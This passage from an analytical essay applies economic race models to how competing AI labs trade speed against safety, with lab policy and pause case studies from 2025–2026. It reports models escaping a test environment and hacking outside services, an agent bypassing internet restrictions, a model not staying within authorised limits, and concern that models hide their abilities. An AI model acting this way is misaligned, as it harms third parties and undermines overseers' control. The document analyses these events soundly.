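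A firm that falls behind can both work less and take more risk, because it decides how hard to work and also how much risk to take. In the extension, every firm gets half of its pace from skipping safety work. A laggard in a price war would have as many accidents as a laggard under collusion if it kept its slow pace but got 79 percent of that pace from skipping safety work.

### Why a laggard might gamble

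Suppose a race ends in a year and the laggard is one step behind. A steady method moves a firm forward one step a year. A risky method moves it two steps or none, with equal probability, so average progress is the same. If both firms use the steady method, the laggard loses. If only the laggard switches to the risky one, it has an even chance of catching up, and losing by two steps is no worse than losing by one. The leader gains nothing from the risky method.

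Cabral (2003), in *R&D Competition when firms Choose Variance*, found conditions under which the same thing happens in a race with no end date. Anderson and Cabral (2007), in *Go for broke or play it safe*, modeled two players who each control how variable their progress is but not its average. Patient players take risks when they are far enough behind and play safe when they are far enough ahead. Under a further condition, both take risks when neither is far ahead, and one of them soon becomes dominant.

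A laggard may even prefer a worse method. Suppose method A works with probability 0.6 and method B independently works with probability 0.4. If both firms use A, and it either works for both or fails for both, the laggard never closes the gap. If the laggard uses B instead, it gains on the leader when B works and A fails, which happens 16 percent of the time. *Increasing Dominance With No Efficiency Effect* (Cabral, 2000) showed that the laggard therefore picks a less promising path, so the leader tends to pull further ahead.

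A firm that falls behind can invest less and take more risk at the same time. In the two-stage race of *Dynamic Patent Races with Risky Choices*, the follower invests less than the leader and is also more likely to choose a riskier path. *Two Ways to the Top* (Andrews, 2016) combines the two effects in a model where the standard research method becomes more expensive the further a firm falls behind. When firms have only this method, both work hardest when the gap is small. Andrews then adds a "crazy" method that succeeds less often but costs the same at any gap. A firm far behind switches to it, and its effort then stops falling as the gap grows. His example is two IBM researchers who found a record-breaking superconductor in the 1980s by testing a class of materials that most of the field had ignored. Neither was an expert in the organic compounds that others favoured, so they gave up relatively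 little by pursuing an unlikely idea.

Real decision-makers may be more cautious than these models assume. UC San Diego's *Aversion to Risk by R&D Managers May Hurt U.S. Economic Prospects* describes experiments in which people chose research projects with predictable outcomes, even though the payments favoured riskier ones. The experiments did not test whether people who are losing a race behave the same way.

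### How long a laggard keeps gambling

*Hail Mary Pass* (Liu 2023) models a race between two firms for a single prize, in which the firm that is behind can quit. Each firm pays a fixed cost per year to stay in. A safe method brings steady progress, and a risky one brings progress that is partly random. The firm that is ahead has a constant chance per year of winning.

Liu found that a laggard always uses the risky method for as long as it stays, however poor that method's average return. If the laggard used the safe method, the leader could do the same and keep its lead until the end, so the laggard would pay its costs for nothing. Beyond a certain gap, the laggard quits. If both methods bring the same average progress, Liu's equations give this formula for the quitting gap, k:

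cosh(k√(2(r + λ))/σ) = (φ + √(φ² + 8))/4

Here r is the discount rate, λ is the leader's yearly chance of finishing, and σ measures how variable the risky method is. The ratio φ is λ times the prize, divided by the yearly cost. The hyperbolic cosine, cosh, rises with k.

The table uses invented figures of $1 billion for the prize, $50 million a year for the cost and 5 percent for the discount rate. The gap is in years of work with the safe method, and σ is 1 unless the table gives another value.

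| Case | Average time until the race ends | Gap at which the laggard quits |
|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 5 years | 2.0 years |
| Prize of $2 billion | 5 years | 3.0 years |
| Risky method half as variable | 5 years | 1.0 year |
| Longer race | 10 years | 1.5 years |
| Shorter race | 2 years | 2.2 years |
| Very short race | 6 months | 1.8 years |

A bigger prize keeps the laggard in the race longer. Without randomness, it would quit as soon as it fell behind, like the follower that cannot overtake in the patent races of Fudenberg and colleagues. Shortening the race makes it cheaper to stay in but leaves less time to catch up, so the gap at which the laggard quits first grows and then shrinks as the race gets shorter.

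Liu found that the leader sometimes takes more risk too. If the risky method is slightly better on average, but not by enough to be worthwhile without a rival, the leader adopts it when the laggard is close to quitting, because a little more progress would drive the laggard out.

In all these models, a firm that gambles risks only its own progress. Skipping safety work is different because it usually speeds a firm up and can cause an accident that harms others. A laggard could bet on an unusual way of training AI systems and still run every safety test, so the models predict less safety work only if cutting it is the laggard's best available gamble.

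### When a laggard deploys unsafe technology

Stafford and colleagues studied a gamble of this kind, in which two states race to deploy a dangerous technology and each learns more about it over time. In every period, a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it can build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. The most powerful version is more likely to win the race but also more likely to cause a disaster for both states. As before, enmity, e, measures how bad losing is compared with a disaster.

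The following example simplifies the model by assuming that neither state learns anything during the race. Each deployment has a 30 percent chance of ending the race, either by winning it or by causing a disaster. The laggard's only version causes a disaster 11 percent of the time. The leader understands the technology better and can deploy an equally capable version that causes a disaster only 1 percent of the time.

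If only the leader deploys, the chance of disaster is 3 percent. If the laggard also deploys, each state is equally likely to end the race, and the chance rises to 20 percent. The laggard deploys if e is above 0.34, meaning that losing is more than about a third as bad as a disaster. If the laggard then caught up and both states deployed the safer version, the chance would fall back to 3 percent.

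A weak laggard has less reason to take risks. If a deployment ended the race only 12 percent of the time, with the same disaster risks, the laggard's version would win 1 percent of the time. The laggard would deploy only if e was above 0.91.

In the full model, states keep learning and can eventually master the technology. When enmity is moderate or the laggard's technology is weak, the laggard waits until it catches up. The leader either waits too or deploys a safer version, and the danger rises when the laggard catches up. When enmity is high and the laggard's technology is fairly effective, the laggard deploys early, and the danger falls when it catches up. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, by contrast, a tie is always the most dangerous position, because a team's safety does not depend on how well it understands the technology.

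Stafford and colleagues also found that a small safety improvement can make disaster more likely. In the example, the laggard waits when e is 0.3. If new research cut the disaster risk of the laggard's deployments from 11 to 9 percent, the laggard would start deploying, and the chance that the race ended in disaster would rise from 3 to 17 percent. A larger improvement could still make everyone safer.

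The paper by Stafford and colleagues is a preliminary draft about governments, and it assumes that a state can win while it is behind. It leaves out the cost of research, so a laggard saves nothing by quitting. Stafford and colleagues expect that if laggards could quit, states would cut corners most when the laggard was close to quitting. This fits Liu's model, in which the laggard gambles until it quits.

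### An experiment with safe and unsafe moves

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) analyses the choices of 338 online participants who played in pairs as rival technology companies. In each round, each player chose a safe move, which took them one step forward, or an unsafe move, which took them 1.5 steps. An unsafe move also paid 1.4 more units of play money, whatever the rival did. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round.

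The player who had gone further won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players got 50 each. Winners and tied players then risked a setback that wiped out everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback rose in proportion to the player's share of unsafe moves, reaching 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group, if every move was unsafe.

Neither of the experiment's preregistered hypotheses held. The first was that players would make more safe moves when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, but players in both groups chose the unsafe move about 56 percent of the time from the second round on. The second was that players' attitudes to risk, measured with a separate gambling task, would predict unsafe moves, but there was no significant link. A group with a maximum risk of 10 percent was added later, and its players chose the unsafe move 64 percent of the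 time. That group also had a different mix of nationalities, so the lower risk may not explain the whole difference.

The result in the title comes from an analysis that Fernández Domingos and Han did not plan in advance. A player was more likely to choose the unsafe move if the rival had just done so. The coefficient for this effect is 0.607 (p = 0.002) after a round in which the player moved safely and the two were about level. For a player who would otherwise choose the unsafe move half the time, this raises the chance to about 65 percent.

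Position has a weaker effect. If both players moved safely in the previous round, a player who was one step ahead chose the unsafe move less often (coefficient −0.296, p = 0.048). But the direction of this effect depends on the player's own last move. The next table combines the coefficients from the same analysis, again for a player who would choose the unsafe move half the time when the players were level.

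| Moves in the previous round | Chance of an unsafe move when one step ahead |
|---|---|
| Both safe | 43% |
| Own safe, rival's unsafe | 48% |
| Own unsafe, rival's safe | 54% |
| Both unsafe | 55% |

A player who had just made an unsafe move was therefore more likely to make another when ahead, which is the opposite of the title's claim. These combined figures are imprecise. The −0.296 comes from an analysis that adjusts for each player's first move, and without that adjustment the coefficient is −0.238 and no longer significant (p = 0.113). In simpler analyses that assume position has the same effect after every kind of round, players who were ahead chose the unsafe move slightly more often, but the difference was not significant. The link with the rival's last move is also weaker in the type of analysis registered in advance, with a coefficient of 0.282 (p = 0.057).

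The result is hard to interpret because players' positions depended on their own choices. Each unsafe move was worth an extra half step, so a player could get ahead only by choosing it more often than the rival. Leaders and laggards may therefore have behaved differently because they were different kinds of people. Assigning starting positions at random, as Kassab and Xie did in their patent races, would separate the effect of position from the player's habits. Players may also have copied the rival's unsafe moves out of reciprocity rather than fear of falling behind.

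The rules also let laggards gain from the unsafe move without catching up, because a player who was sure to lose earned an extra 1.4 units from each unsafe move and faced no setback. Players paid nothing for research and could not quit or slow down, so the experiment could not show whether laggards would rather give up than take more risk.

The experiment does not test the escape-competition effect either, because it varied only the maximum risk and kept competition the same for every pair. A tied player always got half of the winner's prize, which corresponds to a Δ of 0.5, or full collusion, in the 2005 model. A test would lower the prize for a tie in some groups, from 50 towards zero, and compare how often tied players in each group chose the unsafe move.

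### Distance, time left and the cost of losing

A developer that has fallen behind has the most reason to skip safety work when doing so would put it in the lead. If safety testing takes three months, a developer two months behind could overtake its rival by skipping the tests, but one a year behind would still be behind. A developer that is far behind should quit if its research costs are high. If they are low, it may continue, like the follower in Fudenberg and Koh's model, which always races to catch up.

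The 2018 experiments on the step-by-step model found that a short time horizon reduces a laggard's effort. Ryvkin (2022), in *To Fight or to Give Up*, modeled a contest with a fixed deadline in which players choose only how hard to work. Both work hard while tied, but effort collapses soon after one takes the lead. A laggard that can also choose a riskier method may gamble instead, because a gamble might close a gap that steady work cannot close before the deadline. Trailing developers who believe the race will end soon will therefore probably either give up or take large risks, depending on whether a shortcut could close the gap.

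Laggards, like tied firms, have a strong reason to take risks if losing the race would bankrupt them anyway. A company with a profitable business elsewhere can survive losing the AI race and would lose much more in a disaster, so it has more reason to slow down. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), when the risk of disaster is high relative to profits, each firm wants to stop only if its rivals stop, so a single laggard that refuses to stop could keep more cautious firms in the race.

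## How closely matched AI labs have treated safety

The companies that build the most advanced AI systems were close rivals throughout 2025 and 2026, and many of their safety decisions are public. In race models, close rivals can rush or they can hold back together, and the labs did some of both.

### How close the labs are

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many tests of AI models into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. On this index, OpenAI's GPT-4 led for about a year after its release in March 2023, and no later model has led for nearly as long. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports Epoch AI's count that the lead changed 17 times after Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024, and that the median model stayed on top for about seven weeks.

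These figures are for models, so they overstate how often one company overtook another. Judging by Epoch AI's scores for the main releases, OpenAI's GPT-5 led from August 2025 until Google's Gemini 3 Pro passed it in November. OpenAI retook the lead 23 days later, and after that its new models mostly replaced its own older ones at the top. The table shows a leading model from each of four companies in June 2026.

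| Company | Model | Score | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.3 | 158.4 to 170.3 |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 161.0 | 158.2 to 169.2 |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 155.1 | 152.5 to 163.0 |
| Meta | Muse Spark | 154.6 | 151.1 to 162.4 |

On this measure, OpenAI and Anthropic were tied, and Google and Meta were 6 or 7 points behind. OpenAI's best score rose by 11 points in the eight and a half months between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 Pro. At that rate, gaining 6 points would take about five months. But on the Artificial Analysis (2026) index, which uses its own scale, Claude Fable 5 was nearly 5 points ahead of every other lab's best model.

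Both indexes mostly cover models that companies have released. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports that OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and, within a week, announced a mathematical proof by a stronger, unreleased model. A company can therefore be further ahead than its products suggest, which makes joint restraint harder in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

Followers catch up quickly. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, models that anyone can download and run trailed the best closed models by about three months on average in October 2025. From January to May 2026, the average lag was four months, or 8 index points. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated the lag in hacking ability at six to seven months.

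In the extended 2005 model, fast copying reduces accidents only if the copied technology is fairly safe. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, could build working attacks from security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet shipped, at about $1,000 per attack.

In 2024, Microsoft hired most of the staff of the AI startup Inflection, and Amazon hired much of the team at Adept. Neither startup kept competing to build the most capable general model. Their exits resemble the discouragement effect, but training costs were also rising fast, and a startup that cannot raise enough money has to stop regardless of what its rivals do. The exits also affect any comparison of labs, because the companies that fell furthest behind are missing.

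All of these figures measure closeness. Nobody appears to have estimated the intensity of competition, Δ, for AI labs.

### Safety rules that depend on rivals

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets out how the company tests for dangerous capabilities and what safeguards it then requires. Under the April 2025 version, OpenAI may lower its requirements for a dangerous capability if another developer releases a system that has a High or Critical level of that capability and lacks comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported that critics of the new framework attacked this provision, among other points.

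The clause fits the prediction that one lab's haste spreads to others, but the clause's last condition limits the damage. Two labs that both followed OpenAI's rule could not undercut each other the way tied teams do in Armstrong and colleagues' model, because each would have to stay safer than the other. The danger comes from a third lab without such a rule. On a safety scale from 0 to 1, a third lab at 0.2 could allow the others to fall from 0.8 to just above 0.2.

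The clause allows weaker safeguards, but OpenAI did not mention using it when it described its new safeguards in August 2026.

Anthropic went further in February 2026. Its earlier policy promised that, whatever other companies did, it would not train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaces this promise with plans that the company expects to carry out on its own and more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic cited a collective-action problem, arguing that if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. It added that this situation had not yet arisen.

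An appendix to the policy lists what Anthropic still promises in relation to competitors.

| Situation | Anthropic's promise |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor is close to one | It will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model can make that argument | It will match or exceed their safeguards, and delay if necessary |
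| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | It will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay |

The promise in the top row resembles the result of Armstrong and colleagues, in which a leader can use its lead to be careful. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, by contrast, a leader that is far ahead keeps racing when the hazard is moderate.

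The table has no row for a tie with rivals whose safeguards are weak or unknown. This case worries Armstrong and colleagues most, and it may be the usual one when labs keep their safety work private. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in cases the table leaves out, and it stressed in an April 2026 update that it remains free to do so, but it has made no promises about those cases.

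The delays in the top two rows also apply only to "highly capable" models. Anthropic defines these as models that could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that have dramatically accelerated AI progress, roughly doubling its speed. In July 2026 it clarified that a model would not meet the definition if the pace of progress stayed constant, even if progress would have been much slower without AI tools. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), an AI-written Swedish summary of a Financial Times report, states that Anthropic activated part of its policy shortly before its stock market listing. This is too little evidence to show which promises now apply.

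Anthropic had another reason for the change besides rivalry. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that under the old policy, declaring that a model had reached a dangerous level could force the company to adopt expensive safeguards or pause, which gave it an incentive not to say so. A company without rivals would also have had this incentive, but a weaker one, because a pause hurts a company more when competitors can use the time.

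The evidence for shortened testing is weaker. Particle.news' *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework to Allow Adjustments Based on Competitor Actions*, a summary of other outlets' reporting from April 2025, mentions criticism of "compressed safety testing" at OpenAI and of its release of GPT-4.1 without a safety report. Shorter testing is not necessarily worse, because automated tests can be both faster and more thorough. OpenAI's framework relies on automated tests for every model it covers and adds longer expert studies where its safety advisers want more evidence. Judging whether competition made the tests worse would require knowing what OpenAI stopped testing.

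### The pauses of 2026

Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment in July 2026 and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and four other services. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company immediately stopped its most advanced models from running in research clusters where they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It later paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the models it was preparing for release, and it kept its largest planned run on hold. OpenAI wrote that the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

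Anthropic also paused part of its work. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), it announced that it had halted external hacking evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks.

OpenAI paused again in September, after an agent in a training run got around its internet restrictions, according to the Press Trust of India (September 2026) in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. It then shelved the October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within the limits of what it was authorised to do, Reuters (September 2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*.

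On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had moved the start of pre-training for its next model from November to January. Pre-training is the first and usually the largest stage of building a model. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security projects, mainly from the teams that train and run its models, and was moving more than 100 others. Eadicicco (2026) describes the decision in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* as a pause in the general release of advanced models. The two descriptions differ, because a company can delay training its next model and still release those it has finished.

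OpenAI and Anthropic both delayed valuable work and took computing power or staff away from it while their rivals were close. These decisions are evidence against the claim that closely matched labs can never slow down.

The delays were short, however. Amodei called six weeks substantial because leading US companies are often only a few months apart, but at the rate OpenAI's scores rose between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 Pro, six weeks corresponds to about 2 points on Epoch AI's index, much less than the uncertainty in any one model's score. OpenAI's August pause was also partial. Smaller training runs continued, and the company began releasing GPT-6 Astra about two weeks after describing the pause.

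By the time Anthropic postponed its next model, OpenAI had paused twice and shelved a release. This timing may have made the delays less damaging, because a lab loses less by slowing down when its closest rival has just done the same. But both labs were also dealing with similar problems, so they could have slowed down at about the same time independently.

### Incidents, regulation and shared loss

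The Hugging Face breach is the obvious explanation for OpenAI's first pause, but OpenAI also cited early evidence that Astra might have reached a Critical level of hacking ability. Its managers told reporters that the new measures were not simply a reaction to the breach, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Both causes raise the risk a lab expects, and in Fudenberg and Koh's model, higher expected risk can make firms switch from racing to pacing even if the gap between them stays the same.

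Incidents explain Anthropic's November delay less well, since Amodei wrote that no security incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted it. But Anthropic had discovered earlier in the year that its models had broken into real systems during evaluations, and those incidents may have influenced the higher standards that caused the delay.

Fear of regulation could also make a lab more careful, either to comply with a law or to make a stricter one seem unnecessary. Some duties already existed before the breach. In May, two months earlier, OpenAI (2026) published a separate framework explaining how its practices align with California's AI safety law and the EU's code of practice. These rules may account for some of its routine safety work, but they do not explain why it paused in August.

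The US government was not pressing for a slowdown. The Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, argued in September that the country could not pause because China would not. Alex Bores, a New York legislator quoted by Axios, said OpenAI had tried to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory outside audits. If he is right, OpenAI may have preferred voluntary restraint to binding rules. That would fit an attempt to head off regulation, but it does not show that this was the motive for the pause.

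Reputation is a related explanation. Fortune (2026) described OpenAI and Anthropic as competing to appear the most attentive to safety without slowing so much that customers would leave for a more capable product. This is the case in which safety helps a firm get ahead, so rivalry could increase it. Investors did not obviously punish Anthropic for its delay. HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic*, citing the Financial Times, reports that Anthropic's shares were up 8 percent soon after its stock market listing. This is weak evidence, because other news can move a newly listed share by that much.

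The labs may also have slowed down because they feared a disaster that would harm everyone, including them. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in September that no lab had solved alignment (making AI systems behave as their developers intend) and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10 percent. A manager who believes this should fear a disaster far more than losing the race, and so be more careful.

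Yet people at these labs had warned of such dangers for years, including when OpenAI wrote its clause on rivals. A belief that was already common in 2025 cannot by itself explain why the labs paused in 2026. The new incidents and stronger models may have made the danger seem closer. If so, shared loss and the incidents are parts of the same explanation.

### Calls for a common limit

Many people in the industry believe competition prevents a lab from slowing down for long on its own. In the summer of 2026, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to support an international system that could slow AI development if necessary. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that the letter cites "intense competitive pressure" as the reason no lab can slow down alone. Amodei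 and Pachocki were among the signatories, and both their companies endorsed the letter within hours. By late September, more than 1,300 computer scientists had signed, according to Fudenberg and Koh.

This is the most direct evidence that labs feel the pressure described in the race models. But it comes from people who have an interest in how others see their choices, and an executive who blames competition makes the company's speed look less like its own decision. The pauses later in the summer showed that a lab could act alone to some extent, though some people in the industry believed the letter had led to them.

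Axios compares the labs' situation to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, no matter what the other does. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, this is true only when the risk is low. Governments would have to punish labs that break an agreement in a prisoner's dilemma, but if each lab wants to hold back as long as the others do, reliable information about the others' progress might be enough.

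Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) called for a slower pace to give safety research and institutions time to catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon expressed support. A second part, published with the November delay, called for laws that would require risk assessments, independent testing and audits, and evaluators inside the companies with access similar to employees'. The laws would also limit the use of AI to build better AI and control the pace of development. Regulators would be able to block a release, or even training, if they judged the risk unacceptable.

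Critics warn that such rules could protect the leading companies from new competitors. Those companies do have an economic incentive to support the rules, because a large firm can bear a fixed cost of compliance more easily. Anthropic's policy asks governments to spare smaller developers unnecessary burdens, but its draft bill for Congress is harder to interpret. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, reports that Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, objects that the bill would override significant parts of state law and set a very high bar for the federal government to block an AI system. A company that wanted only a common limit would have little reason to make it hard to enforce, though it might fear arbitrary decisions by officials.

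The labs reached only one agreement, and it was voluntary. In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia committed to four layers of safety controls and audits. The accord sets no penalties and, as Gan points out, no limit on speed. Its audits could still matter for Anthropic's policy, because the company's promise to match careful competitors applies only if it has strong evidence of how careful they are. The audits could provide that evidence only if rivals received the results and the results were detailed enough for them to trust.

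### What is known about safety spending

No leading lab appears to regularly publish the total money, staff or computing power it devotes to safety. The public figures cover particular projects. In November, Anthropic was moving more than 100 extra employees to safety work, but outsiders can't tell how large an increase this was without knowing how many employees already did such work. The company also reported finding and fixing more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems, but that figure doesn't show how much the work cost.

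OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring systems use about 20 percent as much computing power as the model activity they monitor. The percentage is relative to that activity, not to OpenAI's budget or total computing power. If the monitored activity used a quarter of the company's computing power, monitoring would add about 5 percent to the total. The estimate covers only monitoring, and OpenAI notes that the amount of computing power needed varies widely between tasks.

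Monitoring of this kind grows with the activity it covers, so a lab that doubled its monitored training would roughly double its monitoring. Safety research is not tied to the speed of development in this way, so its share of spending could fall even as the amount spent on it rose. Outsiders cannot check whether this is happening without totals for spending on both safety and development. They know more about development spending. Calvin's list of ways in which Anthropic is racing includes deals for $500 billion worth of computing power, but much of that will serve customers, so the figure is weak evidence of the balance between research and safety.

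Whether a lab spends enough on safety depends on the dangers it faces as well as on its budget. Before the breach, OpenAI's monitoring focused on internal use and its most advanced training runs, but did not cover every run in which a model could use tools. Its safeguards were therefore inadequate for its models in July, however much they had cost. OpenAI has since spent more, but its models have also become more capable, so the higher spending does not show that its safeguards are now adequate.

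Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) judges the expected harm from known misalignment in its models to be low, but lists reasons this might be wrong, including that the models may be better at hiding their abilities than the company believes. METR questioned the report's methods but agreed that the risk was low, according to thezvi. In September, Hubinger wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to align superintelligence and was not clearly on track to produce one. These judgments are compatible because the report covers existing models and Hubinger was writing about much more powerful ones.

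Anthropic also publishes goals for its safety work. In February 2026 it set a goal of building an internal method for finding ways around its safeguards against biological and chemical weapons that would do at least as well as all the outsiders in its bug bounty programme combined. It reached this goal in October, almost three months early, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*. Outsiders can judge the adequacy of safety work better from such targets than from a budget, but Anthropic chooses the targets itself and could choose easier ones under competitive pressure.

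### Why the cases cannot identify a cause

OpenAI had close rivals both in April 2025, when it adopted its clause on competitors, and in August 2026, when it paused training. Close competition alone therefore cannot explain why it acted differently. Between those dates, its models became much more capable, one of them caused a serious incident, and new laws took effect. Because these changes happened in the same period, their effects cannot be separated.

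Comparing labs has the same problem. OpenAI and Anthropic both had models that broke into outside systems, operated under the same laws, and had employees who signed the same letter. There are also too few labs to compare. Perhaps half a dozen companies are near the frontier, whereas the British study of competition and patents covered 311 firms and still left room for dispute.

Safety decisions also change how close the labs are. A lab that delays its next model loses ground, and one that skips tests may catch up. If careful labs tended to have rivals close behind them, that might be because their caution had shrunk their lead, not because close competition had made them careful.

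The public record is uneven because companies announce pauses, while shortened tests usually become public only if an employee talks about them. Labs could have made many small cuts to safety work while their announced pauses were attracting attention. They could also have done a good deal of careful work that they never described because it involved trade secrets or weaknesses that attackers could use.

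Repeated measurements at the same lab would provide better evidence. For each new model, a lab could record how many days it spent on testing, how much staff time and computing power went into safety, which planned checks it dropped, and how far ahead or behind it believed it was. Researchers could then look for cases where the gap changed for reasons unrelated to safety, such as a fire at a rival's data centre or a delayed shipment of chips. If a lab repeatedly dropped more checks after its lead shrank in this way, that would be much stronger evidence than any single policy or pause. Labs release models often enough to produce dozens of observations within a few years, and evaluators inside the companies could collect them in the same format at each lab.
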